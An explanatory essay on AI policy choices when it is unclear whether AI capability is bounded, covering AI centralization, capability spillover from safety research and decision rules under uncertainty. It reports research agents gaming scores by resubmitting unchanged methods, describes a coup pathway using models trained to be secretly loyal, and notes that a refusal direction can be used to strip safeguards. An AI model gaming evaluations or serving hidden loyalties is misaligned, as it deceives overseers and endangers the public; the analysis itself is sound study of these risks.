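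High expectations for AI can therefore lead to secrecy in two ways, through fear of what others might build, which is a safety argument, and through the cost of building it first, which is a commercial one. A company that expected AI to level off as a profitable tool would also have commercial reasons to hide its methods, so secrecy alone is weak evidence of how capable its leaders think AI can become.

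The trial did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding promise. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on his complaint about the move to a for-profit structure (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

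Musk said he would appeal, The Free Press Journal reported. If the case had gone further, the court would have decided whether the founders misused his donations and broke promises to him to pursue a commercial path, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. Even a finding in Musk's favour would not show that OpenAI kept GPT-4's methods secret only for money, since its leaders could have wanted both the income and the protection.

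## Centralizing AI development in one project

OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to build powerful AI first, and the United States now has several companies at the frontier. Some people want to combine the most advanced work in one project instead. If machine capability is bounded, this would mostly reduce competition and innovation. If it is unbounded, a single project could prevent a catastrophe, but it could also give whoever controls it permanent power over everyone else.

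### Four proposals

The best-known proposal is a national project modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress on the security implications of trade with China (*2024 Executive Summary*, 2024). A programme to race to AGI was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The commission wanted Congress to allow multiyear contracts with companies, and it wanted the Pentagon to give the project its highest priority for supplies. Although the comparison to the Manhattan Project suggests a single project, this plan could leave the companies separate and simply pay them to go faster.

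A merged Western project would go further and replace the competing companies. The research organization Forethought examines this idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

Under a third proposal, governments would build AGI together in an international laboratory. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines how desirable this would be and what the best version would look like. One model is Intelsat, the international consortium that ran communications satellites. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, has discussed how a US-led coalition could likewise treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon or a science project.

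The most ambitious proposal is a worldwide monopoly. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose an international body that would develop advanced AI while its members ban everyone else from doing so. Narrow AI, which does specific tasks, would still be allowed. Unlike an international laboratory, which can exist alongside private companies, a monopoly fails if even one country with enough chips ignores the ban.

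### What changes when several projects become one

If they merged, companies in the same country would no longer have to cut safety to beat each other, and in Armstrong's model of the AI race, fewer teams usually meant less risk. Forethought expects a smaller benefit than this suggests. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could restrain a race between companies without merging them. Competition also gives companies a reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research. In a bounded world, the race mostly produces unreliable products, which customers and courts can deal with. In an unbounded world, one hurried company could cause a catastrophe, so ending the race matters far more. But a merger might not end the race with China, since China could respond with a merged project of its own.

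The effect on security depends on how attackers react. Suppose each of three companies has a 20% chance of having its weights stolen, and the thefts are independent. The chance that at least one company loses its weights is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, compared with 20% for a single project with equally good defences. But a single project is a more tempting target, and if determined attackers raised its risk to 50%, centralizing would not reduce the risk. The government could also help the three companies defend themselves. If this cut each company's risk to 5%, the combined risk would be 14%, less than the single project's 20%.

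Forethought thinks the US government could provide or require such security, but the government doesn't seem to have succeeded so far. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin says it's entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. Theft reduces a company's lead in a bounded world, but in an unbounded one it could give a rival or a criminal the power to overcome any opposition.

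Centralization could speed up or slow down AI progress. Pooling chips gives a one-time boost, but bureaucracy and the lack of rivals slow progress every year. Suppose AI gains 10 points a year with several companies. If a merger adds 5 points at once but cuts later progress to 8 points a year, the single project is ahead for two and a half years and behind after that. Slower progress is again a loss in a bounded world, but it helps in an unbounded one because safety research needs the time. However, Forethought warns that a government that centralized to beat China might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a bigger lead.

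A single project also has to choose its methods for everybody. If machine capability is bounded, the drawback is that promising ideas go untried. If it is unbounded, a mistake about how to control AI may go unnoticed because nobody else is trying a different approach.

Several projects may be no safer, however, if each cuts corners. Suppose three hurried companies each have a 10% chance of losing control of their AI, and any one failure would be a catastrophe. If the failures are independent, the combined risk is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, so a single project would be safer even with a risk of 25%. If the companies all use the same methods and would fail together, the combined risk is closer to 10%, but then having several projects doesn't add much diversity.

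Rivals also provide scrutiny, since they are among the few outsiders with the skill and incentive to expose a developer's mistakes. A government project that kept its work secret would lose much of this scrutiny. In a bounded world, users would still find many faults, and somebody could correct them afterwards. In an unbounded world, a hidden fault in the strongest system may be impossible to correct once people find it.

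Finally, centralizing gives more power to the people in charge. Forethought identifies three ways this happens:

- The project gathers more resources than any one company had, without competitors to hold it in check.
- Everybody else gets less access to advanced AI, because the project doesn't need to sell its best models to keep up with rivals.
- The project works more closely with the government than several companies could, since there is only one president to deal with.

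In a bounded world, people might have to please officials to get access to AI, as well as pay the higher prices that any monopoly charges. In an unbounded world, the danger is again permanent rule by a small group.

### From control of a project to control of a state

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who want to seize a country today need soldiers to obey them and officials and workers to keep it running, any of whom can refuse. Davidson explained to Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, that AI could make their cooperation unnecessary.

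With a single project, the path to power might look like this:

1. The government merges the frontier companies, and a few leaders get privileged access to the strongest models.
2. Somebody in the project trains the models to be secretly loyal to those leaders. No rival has comparable expertise to discover this.
3. The army and the civil service adopt the models, which replace many of the people who could have refused an illegal order.
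4. The leaders use the models to take control.

Davidson describes three ways to carry out the last step. In a military coup, the plotters subvert the existing armed forces. A private group might instead build its own AI-controlled forces, such as an army of drones. An elected leader could use AI to dismantle courts, elections and other checks on power. That leader might not need secret loyalties, because the law may already give the president control of the project.

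The two worlds differ most at the third step. If AI can't replace enough soldiers and officials, many of the people who could stop a coup are still in place. A low ceiling on AI capability doesn't remove the danger entirely, because governments have become dictatorships without AI, and AI can also help a ruler watch opponents and stop them from organizing.

Centralizing may even make limited AI strong enough for a coup, because it can lower R, the power needed to overcome organized human opposition. Suppose that AI levels off at 8, and that R is 10 if everyone can buy strong AI but only 6 if the project keeps it. That level of AI is then enough to overcome the opposition if one secretive project controls it, but not if several companies compete to sell their models. This still counts as a bounded world because the classification uses the baseline R of 10, and the lost protection is a harm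 of centralizing. A project that sells access widely would avoid most of that harm.

### Forethought's tentative answer

Forethought is very unsure whether a single Western project would be good or bad, and thinks nobody should be confident that it would be good. Its best guess is that centralizing would probably do net harm because it concentrates power. It doubts that the benefits would outweigh this harm, since China would probably speed up in response and the government could regulate several companies instead.

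This judgement depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do, and says it hasn't modelled the trade-off between this risk and the concentration of power. Someone who expects companies in a race to lose control of their AI has much more reason to accept a powerful government project. Forethought also says it could be wrong if only a single project can be secure enough, or if good regulation of several companies is politically impossible.

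Some people want to centralize now because they think centralization will happen anyway, and they would rather have a well-designed project early than a bad one later. Forethought agrees that this would be better if centralization were inevitable, but doesn't think it is. Rising costs reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If training AGI costs $100 billion and brings in $250 billion, two companies can each spend the $100 billion, split the revenue, and make $25 billion each in profit. Governments can also get what they need for national security through contracts with several companies.

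A leading company might still pull so far ahead that it becomes a monopoly without a merger. To prevent this, Forethought suggests that the leader could be required to offer cheap access to models close to its best one. It might also have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Selling the weights would keep rivals closer but give thieves more places to steal them from.

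### The same project under two kinds of control

Forethought thinks the choice between one project and several matters less than the difference between a good and a bad version of either. Two possible versions of a merged American project show why.

In the first version, a director runs the project and answers only to the president. Together they decide what to train, who may use the strongest model and what for. This allows quick decisions and limits access to the weights to a few people. The arrangement resembles the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, which War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* uses to illustrate the danger of giving one person too much responsibility. Some other nuclear powers require more than one person to decide. A nuclear launch needs crews to carry out the order, whereas advanced AI might be able to carry out orders by itself.

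The second version is based on one of Forethought's suggestions. The project only trains the underlying models and tests their safety, and it must share models close to its best with several companies, which adapt and sell them. To use or release a stronger model, the project needs the consent of all three of a government agency, a panel chosen by Congress and independent inspectors. Each could hold something like a golden share, a special share that lets its owner veto certain decisions. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim mentions proposals to give governments such vetoes over AI companies when public safety is at risk. But three vetoes may give little more protection than one if the president can choose or dismiss everyone who holds them.

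The risks in this table are invented and apply to an unbounded world:

| | Several companies | One project, single executive | One project, divided control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 20% | 12% | 14% |
| A small group takes permanent power | 5% | 20% | 6% |
| Either happens | 25% | 32% | 20% |

Both versions make an AI catastrophe less likely than competition among several companies does. The single executive reduces that risk slightly more because fewer people have access to the strongest model. But total risk rises by 7 percentage points under a single executive and falls by 5 under divided control.

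Suppose that in a bounded world, the loss of competition and innovation is as bad as 1 percentage point of catastrophe risk. The single-executive project is then harmful in both bounded and unbounded worlds. Only the value of the project under divided control reverses, from −1 in a bounded world to +5 in an unbounded one. That project breaks even when the probability of an unbounded world is 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%.

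If competition is more dangerous, even a project under a single executive may be worth accepting. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe with several companies is 40%, and each version of the project reduces it by the same proportion as before. The total risk is then 45% with several companies, 44% under a single executive and 34% under divided control. People who agree about the danger of a coup can therefore still disagree about centralizing if they disagree about the danger of competition.

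Divided control also has to last. Competition forces companies to offer good products, but a single project follows its rules only as long as somebody enforces them. Forethought hasn't seen a convincing plan for stopping a project from ignoring its rules once it has enormous power. Let k be the probability that divided control fails and a single executive takes over. With the original numbers, the project's value in an unbounded world is 5(1 − k) − 7k, or 5 − 12k, so it is harmful there if k is above about 42%. A government could lower k by having the project sell access and submit to inspection from the start, before it controls anything decisive.

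### What governments have done so far

The AI programmes American officials have started look quite different from the Manhattan Project, though officials often compare AI to it. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. That November, the government launched the Genesis Mission, which it described as comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports that the mission's first round supports 278 separate projects, chosen from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. The mission aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years by giving researchers better AI, which would be worth doing even if machine capability is bounded.

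The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also left the companies separate. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so it doesn't give the government control of any company's models.

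On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*, so the name is little evidence of what the force expects of AI. The other members are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult AI companies, consumers and religious organizations, among others.

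Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that the force won't be a research laboratory. It has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role. Trump has not said what powers it will have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that the risk of not being first is high.

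The Justice Department followed on 5 November with a task force of its own, which coordinates AI investigations and recommends enforcement priorities. If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges in such cases, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that "American innovators" would continue to power development, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

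The government is centralizing oversight of AI more than its development. But the Super Intelligence Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, so if it later grew into a national project, it would start out close to the version controlled by a single executive. Giving Congress or independent inspectors a veto would probably take a new law. By Wiblin's count, the Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. Passing such a law over Trump's veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need many Republican votes.

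State ownership is also publicly disputed. Spencer Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. Adam Thierer argues the opposite in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and says every major technological revolution brings calls for central management. Thierer's comparison with earlier technologies is most convincing if machine capability is bounded, while Ackerman's comparison with weapons is most convincing if it is not. Even if Ackerman is right about the danger, nationalization could just move control from the oligarchs to a president.

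International centralization looks further away. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. The US government had tightened its technology restrictions on China days earlier. At the APEC summit there, Trump said the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. A worldwide monopoly would require both countries to give up their own frontier projects and let inspectors verify it.

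## Funding safety research that also makes AI more capable

A government or charity that has no say over who builds AI can still pay for research on making it safe. Some of this research also makes AI more capable, and how much it does so is its *capability spillover*. The spillover is a bonus in a bounded world, because it gives people better tools, but in an unbounded world it can do more to hasten dangerous systems than the research does to make them safe.

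### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the methods behind ChatGPT. A language model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because many texts continue that way. In RLHF, developers have the model write several answers to the same request and ask people which they prefer. They use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much people will like an answer. The language model then produces more answers, and developers adjust it toward those that the reward model scores highly.

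Paul Christiano began working on RLHF at OpenAI in 2017 for safety reasons. People find it hard to write down exactly what they want from an AI system, but they can often recognize good behaviour. He also wanted to build on the method later so that AI systems could help people judge work too difficult for them to evaluate alone. But the same training also made models better at following instructions and less likely to embarrass the companies that sold them.

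Christiano defends RLHF research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argues that harder safety problems are difficult to work on before anyone has built a simple solution and seen where it fails. He also thinks RLHF added little to capability, since training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and others would have developed RLHF once it became profitable. His "wild guess" is that his own work from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

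Holding the method back might also have caused trouble later, because people would have underestimated what models could do and progress would have been more abrupt once somebody found out. Christiano also thinks, for much the same reason as Amodei, that an early delay is worth less than a late one.

One commenter replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. The commenter thought ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and had the effect of about $10 billion in extra AI investment. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to the convenient chat format and to people not having noticed how good language models had become. He estimated that its release brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while the commenter estimated eight to sixteen weeks.

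The closest thing to an experiment is a comparison of two OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers, and trained text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement. However, OpenAI may also have trained it on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

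Another commenter argued that Christiano's research could not have done good. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that one has to weigh the harm against the benefits.

### The safety range and the capability frontier

Joe Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* gives a simple way to compare the two effects. A developer's *capability frontier* is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, and its *safety range* extends to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the safety range. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, stresses that this is a toy model, since capability has many dimensions and safety comes in degrees.

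Suppose a project adds s points to the safety range and c points to the frontier. One project develops a lie detector for AI models. It has s = 3, and it has c = 2 because the detector also helps developers find ordinary mistakes. Another project develops a training method that makes models more obedient and much more useful, with s = 1 and c = 4.

| Project | Value in an unbounded world (s − c) | Value in a bounded world (c) |
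|---|---|---|
| Lie detector | +1 | +2 |
| Training method | −3 | +4 |

The last column assumes that the ceiling on AI capability lies inside the safety range. In that case, developers can already handle any AI that could be built, so widening the range adds nothing and the spillover is simply a benefit. If the ceiling lies above the safety range, AI can still cause accidents even though its capability is bounded, and s keeps some of its value.

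The lie detector is worth funding in both worlds, but the value of the training method reverses between them. If a point counts equally in both worlds, the training method breaks even when the probability of an unbounded world is 4/7, or about 57%. If a point counts ten times as much in an unbounded world, the break-even probability falls to 4/34, or about 12%.

The reversal also depends on how developers behave. If they always stopped at the limit of the safety range, the training method's spillover could not result in AI beyond that limit, so it would do no harm. The spillover would also do no harm if powerful AI turned out to be easy to control and the safety range had no limit.

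### How much the lost time matters

Spillover does harm by making powerful systems arrive sooner, so the loss is the safety work that people would have done in the extra time. Subtracting c from s instead treats each point of spillover as the loss of a full point of safety.

Suppose the frontier advances by 10 points a year. The training method's 4 points of spillover then make every later system arrive 0.4 years, or about five months, earlier. If other research widens the safety range by h points a year, the project changes the range at the time a given system arrives by 1 − 0.4h points. With h = 10, the change is −3, as before. With h = 1, it is +0.6, so the project does good even in an unbounded world. The project breaks even at h = 2.5.

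A low h is plausible if safety researchers need stronger models, either to study, as Anthropic argues, or to help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe this as an argument for racing, since slowing AI development would then slow safety research too.

*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* (2026) tested this idea by having a language model score 477 safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025. Only 2.7% needed the capabilities of frontier models for their central result. Stronger models helped with another 32.9%, and the remaining 64.4% either used no AI models or did not need the most advanced ones. Among the most cited quarter, 7.3% needed frontier capabilities and stronger models helped with another 47.9%.

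This suggests that much safety research would continue during a delay, so h is probably not close to zero. But the analysis counts papers and doesn't measure how far each one extends the safety range. One result from a frontier model could be worth more than a hundred results from older models.

### If someone else would have found it anyway

The baseline matters as much as the size of the spillover. Suppose other researchers would have discovered the capability part of the training method three months later. The project then raises the frontier by 4 points for only three months. If no dangerous system arrives in those months, the lasting effect in an unbounded world is the 1-point gain in safety, so the project's value changes from −3 to +1. In a bounded world, people still benefit from getting better products three months earlier, though less than before, so the project's value is now positive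 in both worlds.

If others would also have made the safety gain three months later, the project does little more than bring it forward. The spillover can also have lasting effects, for example if an early product attracts investors and competitors who stay. If a quarter of the 4 points is permanent, c is 1 and the training method just breaks even in an unbounded world.

The dispute over RLHF is largely about these numbers. If the frontier advances by 10 points a year, Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks equals 0.2 to 0.8 points, and the commenter's estimate of eight to sixteen weeks equals 1.5 to 3.1 points. If RLHF widened the safety range by 1 point and each point of spillover reduced safety by a full point, RLHF was a net benefit by Christiano's estimate and a net harm by the commenter's. Both estimates cover ChatGPT's whole effect, so RLHF's own share would be smaller. In a bounded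 world, there would be little to argue about, because getting useful chatbots a few weeks earlier is a benefit.

### Safety tests that measure capability

A funder might hope to measure s by testing models for safety before and after a project. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks of the time mostly measured general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined its results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, then checked how closely these scores correlated with the models' ranking on each safety benchmark. A positive correlation means that more capable models tend to score as safer.

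| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Moral judgement | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79% |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Social bias | −37% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. A better score on TruthfulQA is therefore weak evidence of safety progress, since a larger model would probably have achieved it without any safety research. But the correlations compare finished models, so they don't measure c. They don't show whether training a model to avoid misconceptions also makes it better at mathematics.

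Later studies found less uniform results. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose harmful actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents. On one of them, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored higher than five of the 21 models. The study also shows that small samples are unreliable, because an apparent strong trade-off between two of the benchmarks among seven models vanished when the sample grew to 18.

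Looking for a single measure of safety may not make sense. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight benchmarks and 192 models and found that three separate factors explained most of the differences: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests that are harmful only in context. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks on the same subject often ranked models differently. A version of BBQ that scores accuracy seems to measure reasoning more than bias, yet it is often the only bias test companies report for a new model.

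Benchmarks are even less informative about *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model. Of the 104 interpretability papers in the 2026 analysis, 86.5% did not need stronger models, so the research depends little on AI progress. It may still contribute to that progress, because understanding a model could help developers build a better one, but there seems to be no good measurement of how often that happens.

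Some interpretability results can also make a model's safeguards easier to remove. In 2024, researchers found that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses a request. Developers can use this finding to strengthen refusals, but anyone with the weights can use it to remove them.

### Research agents that work on safety

AI systems can now do some safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study partly by Anthropic staff, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to correct ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy and inventing facts. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes,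 and a separate program then scored the result. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced general knowledge, mathematical ability or instruction-following.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. On the jailbreak fault, where users trick a model into answering harmful requests, the agents combined safety training with edits to the refusal direction.

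For comparison, 28 experienced researchers, given up to eight hours each, proposed ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

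In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit covers only those faults, so it doesn't show that the two versions are almost equally safe in general.

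Automated safety research is the strongest current case of capability spillover because the agents that do it can speed up all AI research. They read papers, write code, run experiments and try to raise a score. If someone replaces the safety score with a capability score, the same agents can do capability research. Chen and colleagues worry that safety may then improve more slowly than capability, because the most serious faults may appear only after days of work, while feedback on capability is easier to get.

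Suppose the frontier gains 10 points a year and the safety range gains 8. If automation doubles the pace of capability research and triples that of safety research, the frontier gains 20 points a year and the safety range gains 24, so the gap narrows by 4 points a year. If automation instead triples the pace of capability research and doubles that of safety research, the frontier gains 30 points a year and the safety range gains 16, so the gap widens by 14 points a year.

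AI companies are already automating their own research, so a charity probably adds little to c by paying to run existing agents on safety problems. It may add a lot by paying for better general-purpose research agents. Carlsmith thinks people should try extremely hard to use future AI labour for safety, and sees a safe automated alignment researcher as an important step towards handling stronger systems.

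Automated research could also make AI look safer than it is. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone may make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Suppose agents report that they have extended the safety range from 50 to 60, but the true figure is 52. A company that trusts them might build a system at 58. If AI capability levels off at 50, nobody can build that system, and the mistake does much less harm. Benchmarks with fixed scores reduce the danger for well-understood faults, but many questions in superintelligence research have no such benchmark.

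Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

### Differential technology development

In 2022, Sandbrink and colleagues proposed a principle for such choices called *differential technology development*. They argue that governments and funders should influence the order in which technologies arrive by advancing those that reduce risk and delaying those that increase it. Ren and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI, calling for research that improves a model's safety more than its other properties.

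A funder following the principle would rank projects of equal cost by s − c rather than by s. They would choose the lie detector, with +1, over the training method, with −3. A project with s = 10 and c = 9 would rank no higher than the lie detector, despite its much larger contribution to safety. In a bounded world, following the principle would lose 2 points, because the training method would have been worth 4 there and the lie detector only 2.

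The rule fails when nobody can measure s and c. If a funder knows only that s is between 1 and 3 and c between 1 and 4, the project's value in an unbounded world could be anything from −3 to +2. Safety benchmarks don't narrow this range much, since many track capability and others give conflicting results. The applicants may know more, but they have a reason to exaggerate s and understate c.

Spillover can also take years to appear. In 2017, a funder could have seen why RLHF might help with safety but had little evidence of its commercial value. ChatGPT provided that evidence five years later, but estimates of how much sooner AGI would arrive because of it still ranged from one to sixteen weeks.

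## Choosing when the sign is unknown

Governments, companies and funders often have to act before anyone knows whether a choice will do good or harm. Decision theory offers them several rules, and people who agree on every number can still reach different decisions if they follow different rules. This table gives invented values for three policies, measured against the baseline:

| Policy | Bounded world | Unbounded world |
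|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | +2 | −20 |
| Restrain | −2 | +10 |
| Staged | +1 | +7 |

Under the staged policy, developers proceed one step at a time, continuing only if the tests at each step go well. This policy is the second-best option in both worlds, but one this good may be impossible to find in practice.

### Expected value, worst case and regret

If p is the probability of an unbounded world, the expected value is 2 − 22p for accelerating, −2 + 12p for restraint and 1 + 6p for the staged policy. Accelerating is best if p is below 1/28, or about 0.036. The staged policy is best between 1/28 and 0.5, and restraint is best above 0.5. So even for someone who is 95% sure that the world is bounded, the staged policy is better than accelerating. Without the staged policy, the best choice would switch from accelerating to restraint at a p of about 0.12.

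This rule uses every number in the table but doesn't account for the quality of the evidence for p. A p of 0.3 counts the same whether it comes from years of research or from a guess. The usual objection is that nobody can justify a single number for a question like this. The result can also depend on very small probabilities. If accelerating would lose 20,000 instead of 20 in an unbounded world, it would be best only if p were below about 1 in 20,000.

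Two other rules don't require probabilities. One is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The other is to choose the policy whose greatest *regret* is smallest, where regret is the gap between what a policy yields in a given world and what the best policy for that world would have yielded.

| Policy | Worst outcome | Regret if bounded | Regret if unbounded | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
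| Accelerate | −20 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Restrain | −2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Staged | +1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Both rules favour the staged policy. They would still favour it if an unbounded world were 90% likely, even though restraint would then have the higher expected value (8.8 against 6.4).

The worst-case rule also ignores everything except the worst outcome. A policy worth +0.9 in a bounded world and +1,000 in an unbounded one would still rank below the staged policy, whose worst outcome is +1. The standard objection is that this is far too pessimistic.

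Regret has the different problem of depending on which other policies are on the list. Suppose somebody proposes a total ban on AI development, worth −10 in a bounded world and +12 in an unbounded one. The staged policy's regret in an unbounded world rises from 3 to 5, while restraint's greatest regret is still 4. The rule now favours restraint over the staged policy, although neither policy has changed and the ban has a greatest regret of 12. A lobbyist could exploit this by adding extreme proposals that nobody intends to adopt.

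### A range instead of a single probability

Test scores and the pace of research provide little evidence about whether the world is bounded, so anyone who assigns p a single value may be claiming more knowledge than anyone has. Some philosophers think people in this position should use *imprecise probabilities*, a range of values that the evidence leaves open.

Each p in the range then gives a different expected value, so choosing between options requires a new rule. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, considers the *maximality rule*, which rejects an option only if some other option has a higher expected value at every p in the range. He finds the rule too plausible to rule out, but does not insist that it is correct.

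| Policy | p = 0.02 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | +1.56 | −0.2 | −6.8 | −11.2 |
| Restrain | −1.76 | −0.8 | +2.8 | +5.2 |
| Staged | +1.12 | +1.6 | +3.4 | +4.6 |

If p lies between 0.1 and 0.4, the staged policy beats the other two throughout that range, so the rule rejects them both. If p lies between 0.02 and 0.6, the rule rejects none of the three, because accelerating is best at the lower end, restraint at the upper end and the staged policy in between.

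Where the range lies matters more than its width. The best policy changes at 0.036, so a range from 0.04 to 0.49 leaves only the staged policy, while the much narrower range from 0.03 to 0.04 leaves both the staged policy and accelerating.

A cautious planner could compare each policy's lowest expected value within the range from 0.02 to 0.6. These values are −11.2 for accelerating, −1.76 for restraint and +1.12 for the staged policy, so this planner would choose the staged policy. Mogensen replies that such pessimism may be rational but is surely not required.

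The maximality rule can give bad results over a series of decisions, as the philosopher Adam Elga showed with a pair of bets. In an AI version, suppose one programme is worth +15 in a bounded world and −10 in an unbounded one, while another is worth −10 in a bounded world and +15 in an unbounded one. Adopting both gains 5 in either world. But if p could be anything from 0.1 to 0.8, each programme has a negative expected value for some values in that range. A government that considers them one at a time may therefore reject both and miss a guaranteed gain.

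### Simple and complex cluelessness

A rule that permits every option does not help a planner choose. Philosophers call this predicament *cluelessness*. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) distinguishes a simple kind, which she considers harmless, from a complex kind that may be a problem.

A man who helps an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. This changes which children they conceive, and one of those children might become a murderous dictator. But not helping could just as easily lead to a dictator. Each such possibility has an equally plausible opposite, so the two cancel out in the expected value. The actual effects probably don't cancel out, since the sum of many random effects tends to grow with their number. But he has no reason to expect them to favour one choice over the other, which is called simple cluelessness, so he can ignore them and help her.

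In complex cases, there are specific reasons to expect an action's indirect effects to be good, other reasons to expect them to be bad, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves gives the example of a charity that distributes malaria bednets. Saving children affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so there is no reason to give them equal weight.

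Sign reversal is a case of complex cluelessness. Publishing a model's weights helps small firms and researchers in a bounded world and could arm a malicious user in an unbounded one. These are different arguments about different effects, so they don't cancel out. But this case is fairly mild, because the sign is clear once we know which world we are in. If the whole range of p lies on one side of the break-even probability, there is no cluelessness. The problem is worse when the sign in the unbounded world is also unknown, as with a safety-focused company that might either reduce the danger there or speed up the race.

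Greaves considers three ways to apply expected value to a range of probabilities. With p between 0.02 and 0.6, they give these results for the three AI policies:

- A liberal rule, which is the same as maximality, permits all three.
- A restrictive rule permits only a policy that is best at every p, so it forbids all three.
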